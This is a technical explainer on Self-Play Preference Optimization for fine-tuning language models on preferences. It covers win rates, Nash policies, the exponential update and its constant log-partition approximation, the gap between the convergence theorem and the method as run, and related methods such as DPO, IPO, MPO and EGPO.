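# Self-Play Preference Optimization and its constant log-partition approximation

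## Preferences, win rates and the game a language model plays against itself

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on preferences, or judgments about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. Its mathematics draws on the statistics of paired comparisons and on game theory. Both lead to the same awkward sum over every text the model could write, which SPPO replaces with a constant.

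### Policies, log-probabilities and KL divergence

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives the probability of the whole response, π(y|x). A model viewed as a probability distribution over responses is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

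These probabilities are tiny. If every token of a 300-token response had probability one half, the whole response would have a probability of about 10^−90. Logarithms are easier to handle because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, here about −208 nats, where the nat is the unit for natural logarithms. Adding one nat multiplies the probability by e, or about 2.72, and adding 0.1 nats raises the probability by about 10.5%.

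Fine-tuning starts from some existing model, the reference policy π_ref, and the change it makes to one response is the log-ratio, log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the log-ratio over responses drawn from the new policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over y ~ π of [ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ]

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. For a prompt with only two possible answers, changing the probabilities from 50/50 to 60/40 gives a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats.

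### The usual recipe: a reward and a penalty

The standard way to tune a model on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It begins by turning comparisons into scores. People see pairs of responses and pick one from each, and a statistical model fits a number r(x,y), the reward, to each response. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which only the difference between two rewards counts:

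P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ( r(x,y) − r(x,y′) ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u)

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers y to y′. If the reward for y is higher by 1, y wins 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, y wins 88% of the time. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change these probabilities.

Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

average reward under π − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

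The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The step size is η, and a larger η means a weaker penalty. Many papers instead write the strength of the penalty as β or τ, and both equal 1/η.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) made the starting point of *Direct Preference Optimization*:

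π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(η r(x,y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) = sum over all y of π_ref(y|x) · exp(η r(x,y))

This policy multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and the partition function Z rescales the results so that they add to one. If we call this policy π_best, we can rewrite the objective as (1/η) · [ log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π_best) ]. The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π is π_best, so π_best maximizes the objective.

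If two responses each start at probability 0.5, with rewards 1 and 0 and η = 1, their weights are 0.5 · e = 1.359 and 0.5. Dividing by their sum, Z = 1.859, gives new probabilities of 73% and 27%.

Nobody can compute this sum for real text. If a model has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, the number of possible responses exactly 100 tokens long has 448 digits, and each response would need its own reward. Z is also the average of exp(η r) under π_ref, so one can estimate it from samples, but every prompt has a different Z and needs new samples and scores. Rafailov and colleagues say that this estimate takes a lot of computation, which makes the formula hard to use as it stands.

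### A cycle that no reward can represent

The recipe has a second weakness, which lies in the reward itself. A reward puts all responses on one scale, and preferences do not always fit on one. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. Three people rank the responses A, B and C:

- the first ranks them C, A, B;
- the second ranks them B, C, A;
- the third ranks them A, B, C.

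Each person's preferences are consistent. If we pick one of the three people at random to make each comparison, A beats B with probability 2/3, because the first and third people prefer it. B also beats C, and C beats A, with probability 2/3. These combined preferences are intransitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. A Bradley-Terry reward can't represent them, because no three numbers satisfy r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A).

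A Bradley-Terry model can still be fitted to such data. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved that the result is the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preferences in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it is compared in the data. For the cycle above, with all pairs compared equally often, the fitted model has three equal rewards and predicts 50% for every pair, which loses the information that A usually beats B.

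Small imbalances then matter more than they should. In a similar cycle, Munos and colleagues make one of three groups of people slightly rarer than the other two. One response now gets a slightly higher reward, and a policy that maximizes reward gives that response every time. Make the same group slightly more common and the policy switches entirely to another response. (This needs a weak KL penalty. With a strong one, a small reward gap tilts the policy only a little.)

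How often an individual's preferences form cycles has long been studied, according to Munos and colleagues. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey, attributes cycles to comparisons decided by different attributes, such as accuracy for one pair and tone for the next. Cycles are easier to demonstrate for groups, because the three rankings above produce one even though each person is consistent. Data for language models nearly always pool many raters, so cycles are possible in such data, but this doesn't show that they are common.

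Bradley-Terry can also fail without any cycle. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the model implies that A beats C 69% of the time, because the odds multiply. If A instead beats C 90% of the time, the preferences are still transitive, but no reward function fits all three win rates.

A model that reads both responses together avoids the problem, because it can estimate P(y ≻ y′ | x) directly. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, which computes one score for the pair and only requires that the score change sign when the two responses swap places, so it can represent cyclic preferences. But without a reward, there is no obvious objective to maximize.

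### Win rates and the Nash policy

The replacement for the reward is the win rate. The win rate of a response y against a policy π is the probability that a judge prefers y to a response drawn from π:

P(y ≻ π | x) = average over y′ ~ π of P(y ≻ y′ | x)

Unlike a reward, a response's win rate depends on the opponent. Suppose a policy gives A half of the time and B and C a quarter each. Counting a comparison of a response with itself as a tie, A has a win rate of 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.25 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 50%. B often meets A and usually loses, so its win rate is about 46%. C usually beats A, so its win rate is about 54%. The average of these three win rates, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is exactly 50%. This holds for every policy and every set of preferences, since a policy that plays against itself must win half the time.

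Averaging once more, over the responses of a second policy, gives P(π ≻ π′), the rate at which one policy beats another. This defines a game. Each player picks a policy, the first receives P(π ≻ π′) and the second receives 1 − P(π ≻ π′). The payoffs always add to one, so the game is constant-sum, and whatever one player gains the other loses. The natural goal is a policy that does as well as possible against its worst opponent:

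maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

A policy that solves this is a Nash policy, meaning that if both players use it, neither can gain by switching. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) named it the von Neumann winner in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* and defined it as a randomized policy that beats or ties every other policy. They used von Neumann's minimax theorem to show that one always exists, even when preferences are not transitive. This guarantee depends on randomizing, because in the cycle every single response loses to some other response two times out of three.

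The Nash policy of the cycle takes only a few lines to find. Let the policy give A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Against an opponent that always answers A, it wins at the rate

a/2 + b/3 + 2c/3

This win rate must be at least 1/2. Since a + b + c = 1, the condition reduces to c ≥ b. Similarly, an opponent that always answers B gives a ≥ c, and one that always answers C gives b ≥ a. Together, these conditions give a ≥ c ≥ b ≥ a, so all three probabilities equal 1/3. Every response has a win rate of exactly 50% against this policy, so no opponent can exploit it.

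In the example of Munos and colleagues with unequal groups, the Nash policy also changes smoothly, shifting its probabilities slightly as the groups change size, while the reward-maximizing policy changes abruptly. When a reward does explain the preferences, the Nash policy is the same as the policy that is best for that reward.

Solving a two-player game seems to call for two models trained against each other, which costs memory and tends to be unstable. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one is enough. Start both players from the same policy and give them the same update rule. The game looks the same from both sides, so both make the same first update, and then the same second one, and so on. They never differ, and the second copy is redundant. In practice the model writes several responses to a prompt,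 a judge compares them with one another, and each response's share of wins serves as its reward. The guarantee covers the average of the policies over all rounds, which approaches a Nash policy; it does not cover the last policy on its own. (Their method is SPO, a separate work from SPPO despite the name.)

### How subtraction removes the partition function

Replacing the reward with a win rate does nothing about Z. The same closed form applies with the win rate in the exponent, and the sum over all texts is still there. The most popular way around it is to look at two responses at a time. Taking logarithms of the closed form gives, for a single response,

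log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) = η r(x,y) − log Z(x)

Here log Z depends on the prompt but is the same for every response to it. Write the equation again for a second response y′, subtract, and log Z disappears:

(log-ratio of y) − (log-ratio of y′) = η · ( r(x,y) − r(x,y′) )

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference of two rewards, so one can insert the left side directly and never fit a reward at all. This is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues. Let h be the log-ratio of the response that won a comparison minus the log-ratio of the one that lost. The DPO loss for that comparison is

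DPO loss = −log σ( h/η )

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) pointed out a flaw in this loss. If one response in a pair wins every comparison in the data, the loss keeps falling as h grows without limit, and the best policy gives the losing response probability zero however strong the KL penalty is. This is common in small datasets, because a pair judged only once always has one response that won every comparison.

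Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and uses as reward the win rate against a fixed policy, the one that produced the data. Subtraction works as before, and the loss becomes a squared distance from a finite target:

IPO loss = ( h − η/2 )²

The one-half comes from counting each comparison in both orders, once with a target of η and once with a target of zero, which together pull h to the midpoint. In a two-response example with η = 1, a uniform reference policy and a response that always wins, IPO settles at 62% for the winner and DPO at 100%. (Wu and colleagues, in their comparison of methods, print IPO's target as η, twice the value in the IPO paper.)

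A pairwise loss subtracts one log-ratio from another, so it constrains the gap between them but not their level. The gap can therefore widen while the probability of both responses falls. This would not matter if the data covered every pair of responses, because probabilities must add to one, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss then has a single minimum. But when each prompt has only one pair, the loss leaves the level undetermined.

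SPPO takes the other route and keeps one equation per response. It works in rounds. In round t the current policy π_t takes the place of π_ref, and the win rate against π_t takes the place of the reward:

log π_{t+1}(y|x) − log π_t(y|x) = η P(y ≻ π_t | x) − log Z(x)

Yue Wu, Zhiqing Sun, Huizhuo Yuan, Kaixuan Ji, Yiming Yang and Quanquan Gu, of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Carnegie Mellon University, released SPPO in May 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2025. SPPO fits the two sides of this equation to each other with a squared loss. It never subtracts one response's equation from another's, which would cancel log Z(x), so it needs a value for that term. It uses η/2 for every prompt in every round.

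## From the exponential update to a squared-loss regression

SPPO's equation comes from a method for learning a game by playing it many times, which Freund and Schapire (1996) described in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*. The player doesn't know the game's rules. In each round, the player assigns a probability to each of n actions, then finds out the loss, between 0 and 1, that each action would have brought. The player keeps one weight per action, starting at 1, and after each round multiplies it by b^loss, where loss is that action's loss and b is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Dividing the weights by their sum gives the probabilities for the next round.

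### The exponential update

To apply this rule to responses, let the loss of a response be one minus its win rate, and write b as e^−η. The factor b^loss then equals e^−η · exp(η × win rate). The first part is the same for every response, so it cancels when we divide by the sum. This leaves the exponential update, from which Wu and colleagues start:

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · exp( η P(y ≻ π_t | x) )  (4.1)

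The sign ∝ means "proportional to". (The equation numbers are those of the preprint. The ICLR version numbers the same equations from 3.1.) Dividing by the sum over all responses turns the proportion into an equation:

π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) · exp( η P(y ≻ π_t | x) ) / Z(x)  (4.2)

Z(x) = sum over all y of π_t(y|x) · exp( η P(y ≻ π_t | x) )

Taking logarithms brings back SPPO's equation for a single response:

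log π_{t+1}(y|x) − log π_t(y|x) = η P(y ≻ π_t | x) − log Z(x)  (4.3)

The same policy maximizes P(π ≻ π_t | x) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t), so each round balances beating the current policy often against staying close to it.

In the earlier rock-paper-scissors cycle, suppose the starting policy gives A half of the time and B and C a quarter each, with win rates of 50%, 45.8% and 54.2%. With η = 1, log Z is 0.5004, and the target log-ratios in (4.3) are about −0.0004 for A, −0.042 for B and +0.041 for C. The new probabilities are 50.0%, 24.0% and 26.1%. C gains probability because it beats A, the most common answer.

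### Fitting the update by regression

With three responses one can store three probabilities and apply (4.2) directly. A language model has no separate number for each response. All its probabilities depend on the same billions of parameters, so a change that raises the probability of one response also moves others. Training has to search for parameters whose log-ratios come close to the right side of (4.3), and Wu and colleagues measure closeness by squared error:

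loss(π) = average over x and y ~ π_t of [ log π(y|x) − log π_t(y|x) − ( η P(y ≻ π_t | x) − log Z(x) ) ]²  (4.4)

If the model can represent the updated policy exactly, the loss is zero at that policy. No other policy has zero loss, because π_t gives every response nonzero probability. The responses are sampled from π_t rather than from the policy being trained, so the model can generate them all at the start of a round.

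The win rate and log Z in (4.4) both involve every text that π_t might write, so the finite-sample version, (4.5), estimates them. For each prompt the model writes K responses y_1, …, y_K, and a preference model compares y with each of them:

estimated win rate of y = (1/K) · [ P(y ≻ y_1 | x) + … + P(y ≻ y_K | x) ]

Z is the average of exp(η × win rate) over π_t. Estimating it requires sampling B more responses from π_t and using the preference model to compare each with the same K opponents. That takes K × B comparisons per prompt, so with K = 5 and B = 100, 10,000 prompts would need five million comparisons. If η/2 replaces log Z, it is enough to compare the K responses with one another, which takes K² comparisons per prompt, or 25 in this example.

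Swamy and colleagues reached the same update independently and published it in January 2024, four months before SPPO. Their framework covers multi-step tasks, such as controlling a robot, and allows any learning rule whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed strategy. Their algorithm reduces to (4.1) when a task has only one step, such as answering a prompt when the whole answer counts as one action. They stated this case but left its approximation for language models to future work. In their experiments, they approximated the update on simulated control tasks with standard reinforcement learning algorithms, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Soft Actor-Critic.

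Wu and colleagues argue that these algorithms are harder to run stably on large language models. PPO clips its updates, and both algorithms train extra networks to predict future reward, while (4.4) is an ordinary regression on a fixed dataset. The regression is therefore the new part of SPPO, since both works use the same game and update.

### The convergence theorem and its proof

Theorem 4.1 of Wu and colleagues concerns the average of the policies from T rounds, π̄_T. To answer a prompt with this average, one picks one of the T policies at random and lets it write the response. The theorem assumes that each round minimizes (4.4) exactly and that η is of order 1/√T. It then bounds the duality gap:

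(highest win rate of any policy against π̄_T) − (lowest win rate of π̄_T against any policy) = O(1/√T)

O(1/√T) means at most a constant times 1/√T. The two rates add to one because the opponent that does best against π̄_T is also the one against which π̄_T does worst. A gap of 0.1 therefore means that no policy beats π̄_T more than 55% of the time. If the gap is zero, π̄_T is a Nash policy.

The proof relies on a bound that Wu and colleagues take from *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), Freund and Schapire's later journal article. Suppose a player follows the exponential update against any sequence of opponents. Then for every fixed policy π,

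(total losses of the player) ≤ [ η · (total losses of π) + KL(π ‖ π_1) ] / (1 − e^−η)

Here the total losses are the loss rates summed over the T rounds, and the losses of π are those it would have had against the same opponents.

To see why the bound holds, average (4.3) over the responses of π. This gives the change in the distance from π over one round:

KL(π ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π ‖ π_t) = log Z − η · (win rate of π against the opponent of round t)

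If π would have won often, the update moves toward it. Between p = 0 and p = 1, the curve exp(ηp) lies below the straight line joining its endpoints, so log Z ≤ η − (1 − e^−η) · (loss rate of the player). The bound follows from substituting this inequality, summing over the T rounds and using the fact that a KL divergence is never negative.

The theorem then follows in four steps.

1. Let the opponent in each round be the player's own current policy. A policy loses to itself half the time, so the player's total losses are T/2.
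2. The losses of π against π_1, …, π_T add up to T times the rate at which the average policy beats π. Rearranging the bound gives

   P(π̄_T ≻ π) ≥ (1 − e^−η)/(2η) − KL(π ‖ π_1)/(ηT)

3. Bound the KL term. KL(π ‖ π_1) cannot exceed C, the largest value of −log π_1(y) over all responses. C is large but finite, because the vocabulary and the length of responses are finite and the model gives every token some probability.
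4. For small η, the first term on the right is about 1/2 − η/4. If η is of order 1/√T, then both η/4 and C/(ηT) are of order 1/√T, so the average policy wins at least 1/2 − O(1/√T) of the time against every opponent. Doubling the shortfall gives the duality gap.

(Wu and colleagues set η = C/√T. The KL term then comes to 1/√T and not to the √(C/T) that they print, which doesn't change the rate.)

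The logarithm in C keeps the bound small enough to be useful. Freund and Schapire's original version starts from equal probabilities, which makes the KL term at most ln n. For responses of exactly 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000, n has 448 digits, but ln n is only about 1,031. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the update to several opponents at once by averaging the win rates against them, and has the same O(1/√T) guarantee for the average policy.

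Even so, the number of rounds is very large. If the strongest opponent always gives the 300-token answer from the earlier example, which has a log-probability of −208 nats under π_1, its KL term is 208 nats. Guaranteeing that this opponent wins at most 55% of the time then takes about 83,000 rounds with η = 0.1, the best choice in the inequality of step 2.

### The theorem and the method as run

Wu and colleagues trained under very different conditions.

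| Theorem 4.1 | SPPO as run |
|---|---|
| True log Z for every prompt | η/2 for every prompt |
| Exact win rates | Estimates from a few responses and a learned preference model |
| Exact minimum of the loss in every round | Gradient descent on sampled responses |
| η of order 1/√T | η of about 1,000 |
| Many rounds | Three rounds |
| The average of all policies | The policy from the last round |

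The first row is enough to show that the theorem does not cover SPPO. The proof needs policies that satisfy (4.3), but Wu and colleagues minimized a loss with η/2 in place of log Z. If any response has a win rate other than 50%, no policy can meet all the targets of that loss, because the required probabilities would add up to more than one. Exact realizability, which the theorem assumes, is then impossible however large the model is.

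Even with the true log Z, the step size would make the guarantee almost useless. At η = 1,000 the term (1 − e^−η)/(2η) is 0.0005, so even after infinitely many rounds the inequality implies only that the average policy wins at least 0.05% of its comparisons. Training may still go well despite the weak bound. In the cycle, however, the exact update does badly at this step size. Starting from 50%, 25% and 25% on A, B and C, the first round moves practically all probability to C, the second moves it to B, and the third leaves it there. A then beats the final policy two times out of three, whereas no opponent could beat the starting policy more than 54% of the time.

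Wu and colleagues acknowledge part of this. The limitations they list include the assumptions that the model is expressive enough and that the generated responses cover the space well. They also say that a constant helps reduce variance only when it is close to the true value. They don't say that the theorem doesn't cover the loss they used in training. The theorem is better read as a reason to try the exponential update than as a guarantee for SPPO.

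### Why the last policy can cycle

Other researchers have mostly objected to the last row of the table. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, point out that a guarantee for the average is of little use for language models, because using the average requires storing every model from training. That would be manageable for three rounds but not for the tens of thousands that the theorem needs, and in practice people keep one model.

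The last policy need not approach a Nash policy at all. In the cycle, the Nash policy wins exactly half its comparisons against any opponent, so by the identity for the change in distance, one round changes the KL divergence from the Nash policy to the current one by

log Z − η/2

This is never negative. The win rates average 1/2 under the current policy, and the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so Z is at least exp(η/2). Every exact round therefore moves the policy away from the Nash policy, unless all the win rates are equal.

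The policy mostly circles the Nash policy. When A is common, C gains; when C is common, B gains, and then A again. Close to the Nash policy with η = 1, a full circle takes about 65 rounds and ends about 35% farther from the Nash policy than it began. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) credits Bailey and Piliouras (2018) with the general result that the last policy diverges. Other authors write that it cycles. The two descriptions are nearly equivalent for small steps, because the movement around the circle in each round is proportional to η, while the outward drift, measured in KL divergence, is proportional to η².

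Swamy and colleagues saw such circles in training. They simulated a four-legged robot on a plane and judged each attempt by its final position. A position lost to positions in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice, positions farther from the center won. By symmetry, the Nash policy spreads its final positions evenly over all directions. During training, the robot's final positions moved in full circles around the center, so they matched the Nash policy on average, but the policy at any one moment did not.

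The policies cycle only when the preferences are cyclic or nearly so. If a single reward explains the preferences, as in the Bradley-Terry model, the response with the highest reward has the highest win rate against every policy. The exact update then raises that response's probability in every round, and the last policy converges to it. How much the objection matters for language models depends on how common cyclic preferences are among real responses.

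### Methods with a guarantee for the last policy

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, stop the drift with a second penalty. Besides staying near the current policy π_k, the next policy must stay near a fixed reference π_ref, the "magnet". It maximizes

(win rate) − α · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_k)

The second penalty pulls the policy back toward the magnet in every round. In the cycle with η = 1 and the Nash policy as the magnet, α = 0.01 is enough to turn the outward spiral into an inward one.

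Wang and colleagues' first result, which comes from earlier work on magnetic mirror descent, is that the distance to the solution shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηα in each step, if η is small enough relative to α. This linear convergence holds for the last policy. But the solution belongs to a different game, in which both players are penalized for moving away from the magnet, and it can be far from the original Nash policy when the penalty is strong. So they solve a series of these games, using the solution of each as the magnet for the next. They prove that every new solution is closer to a Nash policy of the original game and that the series converges to one, but they don't give a rate for the whole series.

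Their practical algorithm differs from this in a way that matters. The magnet also serves as the opponent, and both stay fixed until the algorithm replaces them together. With a fixed opponent, k exact steps of the rule above produce

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( c · P(y ≻ π_ref | x) ), where c = (1/α) · (1 − (1 + ηα)^−k)

This is (4.1) with step size c, so in the cycle it would spiral outward as before. The guarantee for the last policy holds only if the opponent changes at every step.

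Zhou and colleagues keep such an opponent and look one step ahead. Their extragradient method first makes a trial update against the current policy. It then goes back to the starting point and makes the real update with the win rates against the trial policy. In a cycle, this means responding to where the opponent is about to be. They too add a penalty α for leaving a reference policy (they write it β), and they prove that

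KL(π_α* ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 − ηα)^T · KL(π_α* ‖ π_0)

where π_α* is the solution of the game with the penalty, π_0 is the starting policy and η is at most 1/(α + 3). Random noise in the win rates adds a constant to this bound but doesn't slow the convergence.

For the original game, Zhou and colleagues choose a very small α and start from a uniform policy. The last policy reaches a duality gap of ε in 1/ε updates, up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ε² for the average policy in SPPO's theorem. These logarithmic factors are not small for text. With the 100-token responses from before and ε = 0.1, their α is about 0.000024, and the bound takes 124,000 updates to shrink by a factor of e.

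But these updates take much less computation than SPPO's rounds. Each SPPO round is a whole regression, and in practice a limited number of gradient steps solves it only approximately. Zhou and colleagues warn that the errors accumulate from round to round. One of their updates takes two gradient steps on a form of the IPO loss, which is pairwise, so log Z cancels. These steps are equivalent to the update only if the pairs of responses are drawn uniformly from all possible responses, most of which are meaningless. In their language-model experiment, they approximated uniform sampling by sampling from the current model at a high temperature, which flattens its probabilities.

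Looking ahead can also work without a penalty. Swamy and colleagues had noted that an "optimistic" learning rule, which uses recent win rates to predict the next ones, would make the last policy converge. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, proved that the optimistic version of the exponential update converges linearly to a Nash policy of the original game, after an initial phase in which the policy may still oscillate. They assume that some Nash policy gives every possible response a positive probability. The cycle meets this condition, but text in general does not, because a string of random characters does worse than a sensible answer against any opponent, so every Nash policy gives it zero probability.

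## The algorithm as it is run

SPPO needs a model to train, a list of prompts and a second model that compares answers. Wu and colleagues trained two openly available chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in separate runs. They took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and ignored its answers. Each of the three rounds used a different third of the prompts.

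Their Algorithm 1 repeats four steps in every round:

1. Sample K responses to each prompt from the current policy π_t.
2. Estimate P(y_i ≻ y_j | x) for every pair of these responses with the preference model.
3. Average the estimates into a win rate for each response, and choose the responses to train on.
4. Starting from π_t, train the policy to minimize a squared loss on the chosen responses. The result is π_{t+1}.

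The loss in the last step is

loss(π) = average over the chosen x and y of [ log π(y|x) − log π_t(y|x) − η ( P̂(y ≻ π_t | x) − 1/2 ) ]²  (4.7)

where P̂ is the estimated win rate. This is (4.4) with η/2 in place of log Z. A response that wins half of its comparisons has a target of zero, and one that wins more often has a positive target. The log-ratio always refers to the policy at the start of the round, so after the first round nothing in the loss ties the policy to the original model.

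### Sampling and scoring

Wu and colleagues sampled K = 5 responses per prompt at temperature 1, which means drawing each token with the probability the model gives it. The responses must come from π_t under (4.4), and a lower temperature would change the distribution by favoring the most likely tokens. One round produces about 100,000 responses.

The judge is PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, far smaller than the models it judges. It reads a prompt together with two responses and outputs a relative score s(y, y′; x), which is positive if the first response looks better. The sigmoid function turns this score into a probability:

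P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ( s(y, y′; x) )

A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a score of 3 means 95%. Five responses form ten pairs. Reversing a comparison gives one minus its probability, and a response compared with itself counts as a tie, so these ten pairs determine the whole five-by-five table.

The formula looks like the Bradley-Terry model, with s in place of the difference between two rewards. Reward differences must add up, but PairRM scores each pair separately, so s(A,B) + s(B,C) need not equal s(A,C). It could score A over B, B over C and C over A at 0.69 each, which gives each preference a probability of 2/3 and reproduces the rock-paper-scissors cycle exactly. PairRM can therefore express intransitive preferences, but how often it does so on five answers from the same model is an empirical question.

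### From five responses to two

The estimated win rate of a response is the average of its row in the table, including the tie with itself. Suppose the judge ranks five responses without ties and gives the higher-ranked response in every pair a win probability of 1. The best response wins four comparisons and ties one, so its estimated win rate is (4 + 0.5)/5 = 0.9. The others get 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. With η = 1,000, the targets range from +400 to −400 nats.

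PairRM's probabilities are less extreme. The last two columns of the table below give the same ranking with a score of 1 between adjacent responses, 2 between responses two places apart, and so on.

| Response | Win rate, certain judge | Target (nats) | Win rate, graded judge | Target (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.9 | +400 | 0.81 | +309 |
| Second | 0.7 | +200 | 0.67 | +167 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
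| Fourth | 0.3 | −200 | 0.33 | −167 |
| Worst | 0.1 | −400 | 0.19 | −309 |

Training uses only the best and worst of the five responses. Wu and colleagues discarded the other three to make the comparison with iterative DPO fair, since DPO trains on pairs. The discarded responses still count as opponents when the win rates of the remaining two are calculated.

These targets are very large. A rise of 400 nats in log-probability multiplies a probability by about 10^174. The 300-token response from the first section has a log-probability of −208 nats, so it can rise by at most 208 nats, which would bring its probability to one.

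Each response's estimated win rate includes a comparison with itself, which counts as a tie and pulls the estimate toward one half. Without the tie, a response that always beat the other four would have a win rate of 100% and a target of +500. With K responses, the tie multiplies the distance from one half by (K − 1)/K, so for K = 5 it has the same effect as lowering η from 1,000 to 800.

Picking the extremes has the opposite effect. If all the responses that π_t can write had a strict order of quality, the best of five random ones would on average beat 5/6 of them, or about 83%. The judge that is always certain puts that response's win rate at 90%, because five samples can't show how many better responses the policy might have written.

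The two targets can differ in magnitude. Suppose four responses are equally good and the fifth is clearly worse. Each good response ties with itself and the other three and beats the fifth, so its win rate is 0.6 and its target is +100. The fifth has a win rate of 0.1 and a target of −400. The five targets always average zero, but the two used in training average −150 here.

This example assumes that the judge scores equally good responses as ties. According to *S-SPPO* (2026), a later variant of the method, the judge often confidently picks a winner between two responses that mean the same thing. If it ranked the four good responses strictly, one of them would get +400 instead of +100, though a reader could find no reason for the difference. *S-SPPO* replaces such verdicts with ties.

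Selection and training also differ slightly. Wu and colleagues select the two responses by their average PairRM score s, before the sigmoid, while (4.7) uses the average probability. One lopsided comparison can add at most 0.2 to a win rate over five responses, but its effect on the average score is limited only by the range of s, so the response with the highest average score does not always have the highest win rate.

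### Settings

Both models were trained with a step size of η = 1,000, or β = 1/η = 0.001. DPO commonly uses a β of about 0.1, but in a different loss. The batch size was 64 and the peak learning rate was 5 × 10^−7.

In each round, Wu and colleagues carried forward the checkpoint after one epoch, or one pass over that round's roughly 20,000 prompts. With one pair per prompt and 64 pairs per batch, an epoch takes about 310 updates and the whole run takes about 940, which is little training for moving log-probabilities by hundreds of nats.

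The learning rate may have been lower than the reported value for most of that time. Wu and colleagues describe a schedule of 18 epochs with a warm-up over the first tenth. Read literally, this schedule has a warm-up of 1.8 epochs, so the checkpoint they carried forward comes from the middle of the warm-up, when the learning rate had reached only about 2.8 × 10^−7.

Hyperparameters were chosen by win rate on held-out prompts, with PairRM as the judge. The same small model also supplied the training signal, although the final evaluation used other judges.

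### The loss for a single pair

Many preference datasets contain just two responses per prompt, one of which a judge preferred. For this case, and to set SPPO beside DPO and IPO, Wu and colleagues write a version of the loss for a winner y_w and a loser y_l:

loss = [ (log-ratio of y_w) − η ( P(y_w ≻ y_l | x) − 1/2 ) ]² + [ (log-ratio of y_l) − η ( P(y_l ≻ y_w | x) − 1/2 ) ]²  (4.12)

The probability can be soft, meaning the preference model's own estimate, or hard, meaning 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. With hard labels the loss becomes

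[ (log-ratio of y_w) − η/2 ]² + [ (log-ratio of y_l) + η/2 ]²

Unlike the pairwise IPO loss, the SPPO loss has a separate target for each response, so the winner's log-ratio has to rise and the loser's has to fall.

Equation (4.12) is not quite (4.7) with K = 2. With only two responses, the win rate of (4.7) still counts the tie:

P̂(y_w ≻ π_t | x) = ( 1/2 + P(y_w ≻ y_l | x) ) / 2

The estimated win rate is half as far from one half as P(y_w ≻ y_l | x) is, so the targets are half as large as in (4.12) for the same η. Wu and colleagues used this formula to test whether K matters. They still sampled five responses and selected the best and the worst, but estimated the win rates from only those two.

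For the best and worst responses of the graded judge above, whose scores differ by 4, the choice of formula changes the targets considerably:

| Estimate | Value for the winner | Targets (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate over five responses | 0.81 | ±309 |
| Win rate over two responses | 0.74 | ±241 |
| Soft label in (4.12) | 0.98 | ±482 |
| Hard label in (4.12) | 1 | ±500 |

Hard labels distort the targets most when PairRM's win probability is close to 50%. If PairRM gives the winner a 55% chance of being preferred, the soft targets are ±50 nats and the hard ones are ±500. Pairing the highest- and lowest-ranked of five responses makes such close calls rarer, but a dataset with only one pair per prompt doesn't have this filter.

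### Public implementations

The paper's repository follows Algorithm 1, with separate scripts for generating, ranking and training. Its loss subtracts 0.5 from each win rate and multiplies the result by 1/β, which matches (4.7). kaykyr's *SPPO*, an adaptation for two home graphics cards, keeps the original instructions. These use the vLLM library for sampling, and their training code is based on the Alignment Handbook, a collection of fine-tuning recipes.

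Many users will instead meet the method through TRL, Hugging Face's library for fine-tuning language models, where the DPO class has a loss option named "sppo_hard". *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for that class, describes the option as an approximation that assigns 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser, which pushes their rewards toward 1/2 and −1/2. TRL defines a "reward" as β times the log-ratio, so these targets are equivalent to the ±η/2 targets in the hard version of (4.12).

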